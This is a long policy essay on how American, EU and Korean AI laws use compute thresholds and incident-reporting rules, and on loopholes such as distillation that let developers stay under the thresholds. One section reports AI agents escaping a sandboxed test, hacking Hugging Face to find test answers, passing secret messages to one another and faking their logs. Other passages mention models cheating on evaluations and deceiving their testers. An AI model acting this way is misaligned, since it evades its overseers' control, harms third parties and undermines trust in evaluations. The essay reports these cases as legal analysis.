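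Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date. The amendments repealed the original text and replaced its coverage test with California's.

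Removing distilled models from the definition narrowed the law. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses that model's answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger model is a frontier model, but the current definition doesn't clearly count its compute toward the smaller model's total. The company would still have duties for the larger model. If a different company had trained the smaller model, that company would probably have no duties under the law.

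In the EU, the smaller model would also fall below the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model. Technology's Legal Edge reports that smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose if the larger model did. That status brings the basic duties but does not by itself put the variant in the systemic-risk category.

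Removing the cost floor made New York's law broader, and the effect would grow as compute got cheaper. At an illustrative price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, the original law would have left out models trained with up to 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the compute threshold, because their training would cost no more than $100 million.

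The change from spending to revenue freed some developers from the full duties and imposed them on others. A start-up with $50 million in revenue might spend $300 million of investors' money training a frontier model. The original law would have imposed its full duties on that company, while the current one imposes only the basic duties. A company with billions in revenue now has the full duties even if its frontier model cost less than $100 million to train. The removal of distilled models clearly narrowed the test.

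### Federal drafts and South Korea

These state laws have no federal equivalent. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses California's definition of a frontier model. If Congress passed it, the 10^26 threshold would apply nationwide, so the federal law would have the same gap as the state laws.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Maldonado says that no model on the market had crossed it when Biden issued the order, and that current definitions have no strong technical basis. The order also used capability to define a "dual-use foundation model", which had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological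 weapons. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks.

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines a test based on use with one based on compute. It imposes duties on "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and separate safety duties on very large models. A hiring tool far too small for any of the three American laws can therefore fall under the Korean one. The legislature left the compute threshold for large models to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP. Like the EU, South Korea excludes AI used only for defence or national security.

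### Four kinds of test

All of these laws sort AI by model, company, use, capability or some combination of these, and each test leaves something out by design.

Laws that **sort by model** usually measure training compute. Developers can estimate this figure before they start training, so they can plan around it. But the test misses capability that comes from other sources, such as better training methods or distillation. Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models do much of their computation when they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include. Lenhart and colleagues note that a fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it.

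**Sorting by company** relies on figures such as revenue or spending, which accountants already produce. It spares small firms paperwork but misses a small firm with a dangerous model. Sorting by revenue can also cover a company too late. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer under California law only in 2028, even if it trained its most capable model in the meantime.

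**Sorting by use** makes sense when the harm depends on the setting. An inaccurate model does more damage when it decides who gets a loan than when it suggests recipes. But a list of uses misses dangers that aren't tied to a particular use. For example, asking a general-purpose chatbot for help with a biological weapon doesn't fall under hiring, credit or any other use on the EU's list. This is one reason the Act has separate rules for systemic-risk models.

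**Sorting by capability** comes closest to what legislators care about. However, someone has to measure the capability, and the company with the best access to a model may prefer not to test it thoroughly. Adams warns that firms may test their models too little, and that some models may learn to deceive their testers. The EU defines capability by comparison with the most advanced models, so an older model can fall below the standard when better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous. The fixed 10^25 line partly solves this problem, because an old model above it stays in the category unless its provider successfully challenges the presumption.

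A law's coverage depends on how it combines its tests as well as which tests it uses. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. Article 3 of the Palermo Protocol similarly requires all three elements for adult trafficking. The EU has alternative routes into its systemic-risk category, so a model that avoids one may still enter by another. This makes the category harder to avoid, but it also makes it harder for developers to predict whether a model will be included, especially if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

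### Should laws cover companies instead of models?

Some critics of compute thresholds would base coverage on the company instead. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that rules for frontier AI should apply to the largest developers, identified by something like their total spending on AI research. They argued this partly because models are awkward to regulate. Developers release many versions of a model, change it after release and build other software around it, while the company is much easier to identify.

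Developers also make many important safety decisions at the company level, such as how well to protect their models from theft, how to use them internally and whether employees can raise concerns. Those decisions affect all of a developer's models, including any that fall just below a compute threshold. SB 53 already requires large developers to write about security and internal use in their safety frameworks, but that duty applies only once a company trains a frontier model.

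A test based only on companies would miss a small team that distils a powerful model cheaply, and it could cover a company that spends heavily on AI but builds nothing dangerous. Companies might also move work into separate firms to stay below a spending limit, although counting affiliates together, as California does for revenue, makes that harder. The case for a company test is strongest when it is an additional way to bring developers under the law. California and New York use theirs mainly to limit who has the heaviest duties, so it doesn't bring in a large company whose models are all below 10^26 FLOP.

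### One developer under three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. It sells access to the model in Europe, California and New York, and has never trained or planned a larger one.

The company has used nine times the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. It must notify the Commission. Unless it can show that the model is an exception, it must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The company's revenue doesn't affect whether the model is classified as having systemic risk.

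In California, the company has used nine-tenths of the compute that SB 53 sets as the threshold for a frontier model. Its model is therefore not a frontier model and the company is not a frontier developer, so its $2 billion in revenue is irrelevant. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models but does not require them to.

The result in New York is the same. The original RAISE Act would not have covered the model through its ordinary compute test, but it might have covered the model if the company had made it by distilling a frontier model. The New York act preserves duties under existing law, so a customer could still sue for fraud, for example, but the company would not have to publish a safety framework.

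If the company trained the model with more than another 10^25 FLOP, an increase of about 11%, it would cross the American threshold and become a frontier developer. Because its revenue is above $500 million, it would then have the full duties in California and, from January 2027, in New York. Its position under EU law would hardly change.

The answer is less clear if a customer does the extra training. Suppose the customer fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The finished model is arguably a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The original company used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the customer used 2 × 10^25, so on a literal reading neither qualifies. A court might instead count the earlier training towards the customer's total, which would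 make the customer a frontier developer even though it did less than a fifth of the training.

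## Which powerful models do compute thresholds miss?

Some of the most capable AI models released in 2026 fall below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP that California, New York and Illinois chose. On 4 December, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of those it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less compute than that to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, did so in a post the same day.

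AI companies usually keep these totals secret from competitors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, McCandlish accepted that publishing the information had a competitive downside but thought the issue mattered more. He also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need.

The totals are low even though they count reinforcement learning, as California's law does. This comes from a clarification by McCandlish, which backslashN reports in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Another contributor to the thread, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that one group of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now reasons from a figure about a quarter as large. A regulator who relied on an estimate like his first one would have wrongly placed those models above the compute threshold.

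### What the disclosure leaves open

Anthropic probably still has company-wide duties under California's law, such as publishing a safety framework, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training just one model above 10^26 FLOP. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded that threshold, and Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have. But the duties tied to a model's release don't apply to models below the threshold. McCandlish also says that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules.

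Anthropic gave no compute total for any individual model, and its statement covers only models it has released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, describes three internal models from August, September and November. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for the best released model. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute those three models took.

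Other companies' totals are also unknown. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the rivals' best models may be well above the threshold. The disclosure therefore shows that a 10^26 threshold misses some frontier models, but not necessarily most of them.

Kaplan's prediction is more troubling for the American laws. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. That company would never count as a frontier developer, so it would escape the duties on companies as well as those on models. It would still need an enormous amount of compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data, so a test based on a company's total spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, would probably cover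 it.

### How fast the line drifts

A compute threshold can cover a smaller share of powerful models each year, even if its wording stays the same, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. A trafficking law that requires travel, by contrast, covers the same conduct until a legislature changes it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. Then they assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

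capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much a developer gains by adding compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. To find k, the researchers took three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same methods, so differences in capability came from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, b rose by about 0.297 a year. That rise lets ln(compute) fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, without loss of capability. Since e^1.77 is about six, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

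At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Ho and colleagues also give other estimates, which change the timing considerably:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA 2 only | 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
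| Average k, most capable models | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Average k, models with the best methods | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| k from LLaMA 3.1 only | 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

The full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, mostly because k is so uncertain. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, which is much higher than earlier studies would suggest. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, but did not have enough data to check this.

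That assumption may well be wrong. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If this is typical, dividing by six every year exaggerates the drift, because each year's improvements would help less as the required compute shrank.

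Even so, the compute needed for a given capability has probably fallen a lot since President Biden's executive order first set the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. If it fell sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP then would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later, not far above the European Commission's rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose. If it fell fourfold a year, the figure would be 1.6 × 10^24, still far below every threshold for the heaviest duties.

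### Reinforcement learning

Part of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures the model's prediction error at the end of that stage, so lower is better. The successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

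OpenAI's models show a larger difference. GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical losses of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a clearly better loss of 0.876. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the capability tests used different settings. Comparisons between models from the same company are safer, and they show the same pattern.

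These figures don't show how much capability reinforcement learning adds per operation, because neither company published how much compute it used for that training. California counts reinforcement learning compute toward its threshold, but a developer that makes the training more efficient can improve a model a great deal and stay under the threshold.

Judging by the same figures, loss would probably be a poor replacement for compute. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt voluntary limits based partly on loss, and wait at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also pointed out that a developer could make its loss look worse almost for free, for example by changing the settings used at the end of pretraining, because customers pay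 for the finished model and never see its loss.

### Loopholes

A developer can also deliberately use less training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examined four ways to do this. The paper was about Biden's order, the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so some of the loopholes it describes are now closed.

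**Fine-tuning** is extra training on a finished model. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then continue on general data and call the rest fine-tuning. Biden's order did not make clear whether this later training counted. The EU's total includes it, and so does California's, at least when one company does both the original training and the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is so common that counting every small adjustment would also cause problems. Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive the 15% figure from a published scaling law in which a model's error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Under that scaling law, developers need 14.4% more compute to reduce the error by 2%, about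 the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably distinguish from noise. The rule would exempt nearly all hobbyists, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of a model's original compute.

**Distillation**, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", is the most serious of the four for the current American laws because New York removed distilled models from its definition. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation, or either of two related techniques, can cut compute by up to about tenfold.

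A tenfold saving from distillation looks like an upper estimate for a frontier model. Some of the evidence for it concerns students that are seven or ten times smaller than their teachers but did not necessarily match them. In the plotted experiment, the best students needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of the same quality, a 2.5-fold saving. Even that could be enough to bring a model below a threshold. Suppose a capability takes 10^27 FLOP this year. After a year of sixfold progress it would take 1.7 × 10^26, and distillation could then reduce that to about 6.7 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold but above the European one.

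A developer could also train the teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "incognito" model. California's law covers it, because a company that trains a frontier model has duties even if it never releases the model. Whether the EU's AI Act covers it is less certain, since the Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market.

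**Model expansion** means adding untrained parts to a trained model and then training it further. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works. Estimates of the compute saved range from 20% to 76%. At the top of that range, a model that would have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch would take 9.6 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. Counting both stages of training does not solve this, because expansion lowers the total compute.

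**Using more compute when a model answers** can substitute for more training compute. A model can produce many attempts at a problem and choose the best, or reason for longer before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer improves performance about as much as using 100 times the training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26.

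The developer or customer pays extra for every answer, which makes the technique unattractive for a free chatbot with millions of users. The cost matters much less to someone who wants a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in one company's software.

| Technique | Possible saving in training compute | Does California count it? | Does the EU count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Little or none | Yes, for the same developer | Yes |
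| Distillation | Up to about 10 times | Student's training, but not clearly the teacher's | Student's training and the generation of its data, but not clearly the teacher's training |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Yes, but at its reduced total | Yes, but at its reduced total |
| More compute per answer | About 100 times | No | Apparently not |

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting the threshold to the technique used to make the model. A distilled model would be covered above 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in Europe, or whenever its teacher was covered. For expanded models, the American threshold would be 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 for a more cautious regulator. These adjustments would close much of the gap, but regulators would have to know how a company made its model. They would also need to update their estimates of how much compute each technique saves as techniques improved,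 and the current estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Too many models above the line

A fixed compute threshold misses some powerful models and also covers a growing number of less remarkable ones. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of four to five each year, and other companies reach the same scale a year or two later.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They projected that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1 times a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts and the range that contained 90% of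 the results.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

For 2020 through 2023, the same method gave ranges that included the true count every time. This is reassuring, although the method was built with data from those years. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 by April 2025.

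The number of regulated models may differ from the forecast. For instance, the forecast includes Chinese models that nobody sells in Europe and leaves out companies that might acquire duties by modifying someone else's model. Such counts also depend on outside estimates of compute, and Anthropic's disclosure raises the possibility that outsiders have overestimated Claude's totals. If so, they may have overestimated other models' totals too, and fewer models would exceed 10^26 than it appears.

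Still, the EU's list is likely to get much longer, and many of the models on it will be far from the frontier. By 2028 the largest training runs may exceed 10^27 or even 10^28 FLOP. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be ordinary by then, but the EU would still presume that it had high-impact capabilities.

A relative threshold would keep the number of new models covered each year steady. Kumar and Manning calculated that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Under the fixed 10^25 FLOP threshold, the median total of covered models rises by about 48 in 2028 alone. But a relative threshold rises as training runs grow, so older models would drop out of the law, as they can under the EU's capability test. It would also still miss efficient models. If one company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would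 rise to 2 × 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall even further below it.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what lawmakers are worried about. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less compute to train. If they want to watch whichever models are newest and least understood, it can rise with the frontier, as long as those models can still be identified by their compute. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. But no single number can both shorten the EU's list and catch more of the efficient models, because the first requires a higher threshold and the second a lower one.

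### The case for counting compute

Supporters of compute thresholds have always seen compute as an imprecise measure of danger. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using it as a first filter, to pick out models that deserved a closer look. As Kumar and Manning summarise their case, more compute tends to mean more capability and more risk, and compute is easier to measure than the other things that go into a model.

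That same year, Sara Hooker objected that many improvements to AI models add nothing to training compute, so a compute threshold misses them. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, he also questioned whether lawmakers should rely on cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 compute threshold but dropped the training-cost test.

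According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common tests as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause would have held the law to a roughly constant level of capability even as developers needed less compute to reach it. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

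Hooker's criticism has held up better than the case for a filter at 10^26. A first filter can safely catch too many models, because a regulator can examine the harmless ones and clear them, but it must not miss many dangerous ones, because nobody examines the models it misses. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, about 20 known models had crossed 10^25 and none had crossed 10^26, so the American threshold was meant for future models, some of which have now appeared without crossing it.

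### The dispute over 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish says the company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. If he is right, the proposal would burden Anthropic unusually heavily, but nobody can check his claim while its rivals keep their compute totals secret.

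David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reach startups. Training costs partly support his objection. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million, so at the same price per FLOP a run of 10^25 would cost about $10 million, which many startups can raise. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a 10^25 threshold would cover 77 models at the end of 2026, compared with 24 for a 10^26 threshold.

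But the objection is much weaker if the lower threshold applies only to large developers, as Anthropic recommends. A startup below California's $500 million revenue threshold would then have no new duties, however many models it trained using between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If a legislature lowered the compute threshold for everyone, the startup would have only the basic duties.

The lower threshold would also soon be outdated. If the estimate of sixfold yearly gains in efficiency is right, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 will take less than 10^25 by about March 2028. With fourfold gains, that would happen by about August 2028.

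## Which harms and incidents do AI laws count?

A law can cover an AI model but not a harmful incident involving it. In 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. California passed SB 53 with developers like OpenAI in mind, but a state official said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

SB 53 defines both "catastrophic risks", which large developers have to plan for, and "critical safety incidents", which all frontier developers have to report.

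### What California treats as catastrophic

The definition of catastrophic risk has three parts, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm. The harm must be very large: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. And the model must do one of three things:

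- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The third part excludes some very serious harm. If a chatbot told thousands of patients the same wrong drug dose and 60 of them died, the deaths would not count, even if a court treated them as a single incident, because bad medical advice is not on the list. If a gang directed a model step by step through a cyberattack that closed a port and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would probably not count either, because a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully oversees it.

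A model's output doesn't count if people could find much the same information from a source other than a foundation model. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count, and neither does harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

Only four kinds of incident count as critical safety incidents. A developer must report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

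The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. But the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, which might happen months later or never. Even then, the developer would have to connect the harm to the stolen copy.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) takes this to mean harm on a catastrophic scale, to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property. A regulator might argue that smaller harm is enough if it came from a catastrophic risk, but the wording doesn't clearly support either view.

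The third category is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, so property damage alone does not count. If a model escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the incident would not fit the second or third category.

Only the fourth category requires no actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

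Under Article 3 of the Palermo Protocol, trafficking is complete before any exploitation happens. In California, the duty to report an AI incident mostly begins later, once somebody is hurt. One might expect a duty to send a short report to begin earlier than liability for a serious crime, since much less is at stake.

### How the bill became narrower

An earlier version of SB 53 required much less harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill in July 2025 and again in September, after most of the changes:

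| Incident | July 2025 version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Reportable; the definition starts above 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Reportable; the definition starts above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
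| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Reportable outside such a test, if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Two groups that represent technology companies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and Anthropic supported it.

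Lowering the casualty threshold widened the law only for risks of harm to between 51 and 100 people, and other changes to the definition of catastrophic risk narrowed it. The July version counted damage from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the law counts only damage from a single incident. If a model stole $10 million from each of 200 banks over a year, the thefts would clearly have been one course of conduct under the July version, but a court might now treat them as 200 incidents. The July version also covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack, so it could have included the gang's attack on the port.

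Legislators also added the exclusions for publicly available information and federal activity between July and September. They specified, too, that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. That exclusion is sensible because bad news about a large company can easily reduce its market value by $1 billion.

Another change narrowed which models the reporting requirement covers. The July version of the bill would have required a company that had trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP to report incidents involving any of its foundation models. The enacted law requires reports only about models above that threshold.

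### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to an "internal-only research model" and calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models.

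OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the open internet. The models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in to look for them. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack a real company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

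Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board they were using, and 700 joined the attack.

### Why did California not require a report?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant the threshold for compute or the one for harm. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since blamed the reliance on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

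McCandlish may be right about the models. All four categories apply only to frontier models, so if every model involved took 10^26 FLOP or less to train, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, however much damage the models did. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train them, so outsiders cannot check whether any exceeded that threshold.

But even if the models were well above the threshold, the harm requirement could have ruled out a report. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the known losses were far below $1 billion. As Arnold and Llerena point out, that excludes the first three categories and leaves only deception.

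When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs now make deception much easier to argue, although a lawyer for OpenAI could say the agents were trying to pass a test rather than subvert the company's monitoring.

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. The exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during such a test.

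Arnold and Llerena consider the last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The state could reasonably argue that the incident met it, because the agents did two of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk: they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the state would also need to show that this behaviour had materially raised the risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in to steal test answers is weak evidence of that.

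The incident's location did not exclude it from the reporting rules. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the legislature clearly expected some reports about models available only inside a company.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic recommends, might therefore have brought the models under the law without making the incident reportable. The July 2025 version would probably have required a report. It covered any foundation model from a company that had trained one above the threshold, and it counted loss of control that damaged property. It also counted deception without requiring proof that the deception increased catastrophic risk.

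State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That is plausible as far as harm is concerned. SB 1047 counted autonomous model behaviour that no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and nobody had to be injured. However, it also used a 10^26 FLOP threshold, so OpenAI might still have had no duty to report.

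New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so their laws have the same gap. Mission Local also lists later disclosures that SB 53 did not cover. Anthropic and Meta said their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May.

### How much should developers have to report?

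In defense of the narrow list, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make AI companies report every breach or hack they are involved in. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports.

Arnold and Llerena reply that the current definition is circular. A developer doesn't have to report anything until it establishes that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen, but officials need the report to help them judge those questions. Arnold and Llerena would make theft of model weights and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. For less urgent incidents, they suggest periodic reports that combine many events.

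Their argument for a wide definition is stronger because the existing reporting duty is light. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It is also exempt from California's public records law, so journalists could not use that law to obtain it. A wide definition would be harder to justify if each report triggered a lengthy investigation.

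Several parties have pushed for a wider law since the incident. OpenAI said in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California must ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let officials order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents these as next steps, and most would need new legislation.

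### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU sets a much lower minimum for harm. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

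Under Europe's definition, a single death is enough for a serious incident, however the AI behaved. The chatbot that gave patients the wrong dose could therefore count as one. The definition also covers harms other than death and injury, such as unlawful discrimination. But harm must have occurred, so an AI's attempted escape that the developer stopped in time would not normally qualify.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was published in July 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. It gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model, including theft of its weights, compared with ten days for a death. A signatory may therefore have to report stolen weights to the European Commission's AI Office before anyone is hurt, while California requires no report in that case.

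The code also names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble items on California's list, but that list has no equivalent of harmful manipulation, which means using AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

The Hugging Face incident looks reportable under the code if the code covered the models involved, because the agents carried out a cyberattack and OpenAI considered the result severe. It is harder to tell whether the code covered those models.

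### Does the research exclusion cover an escaped agent?

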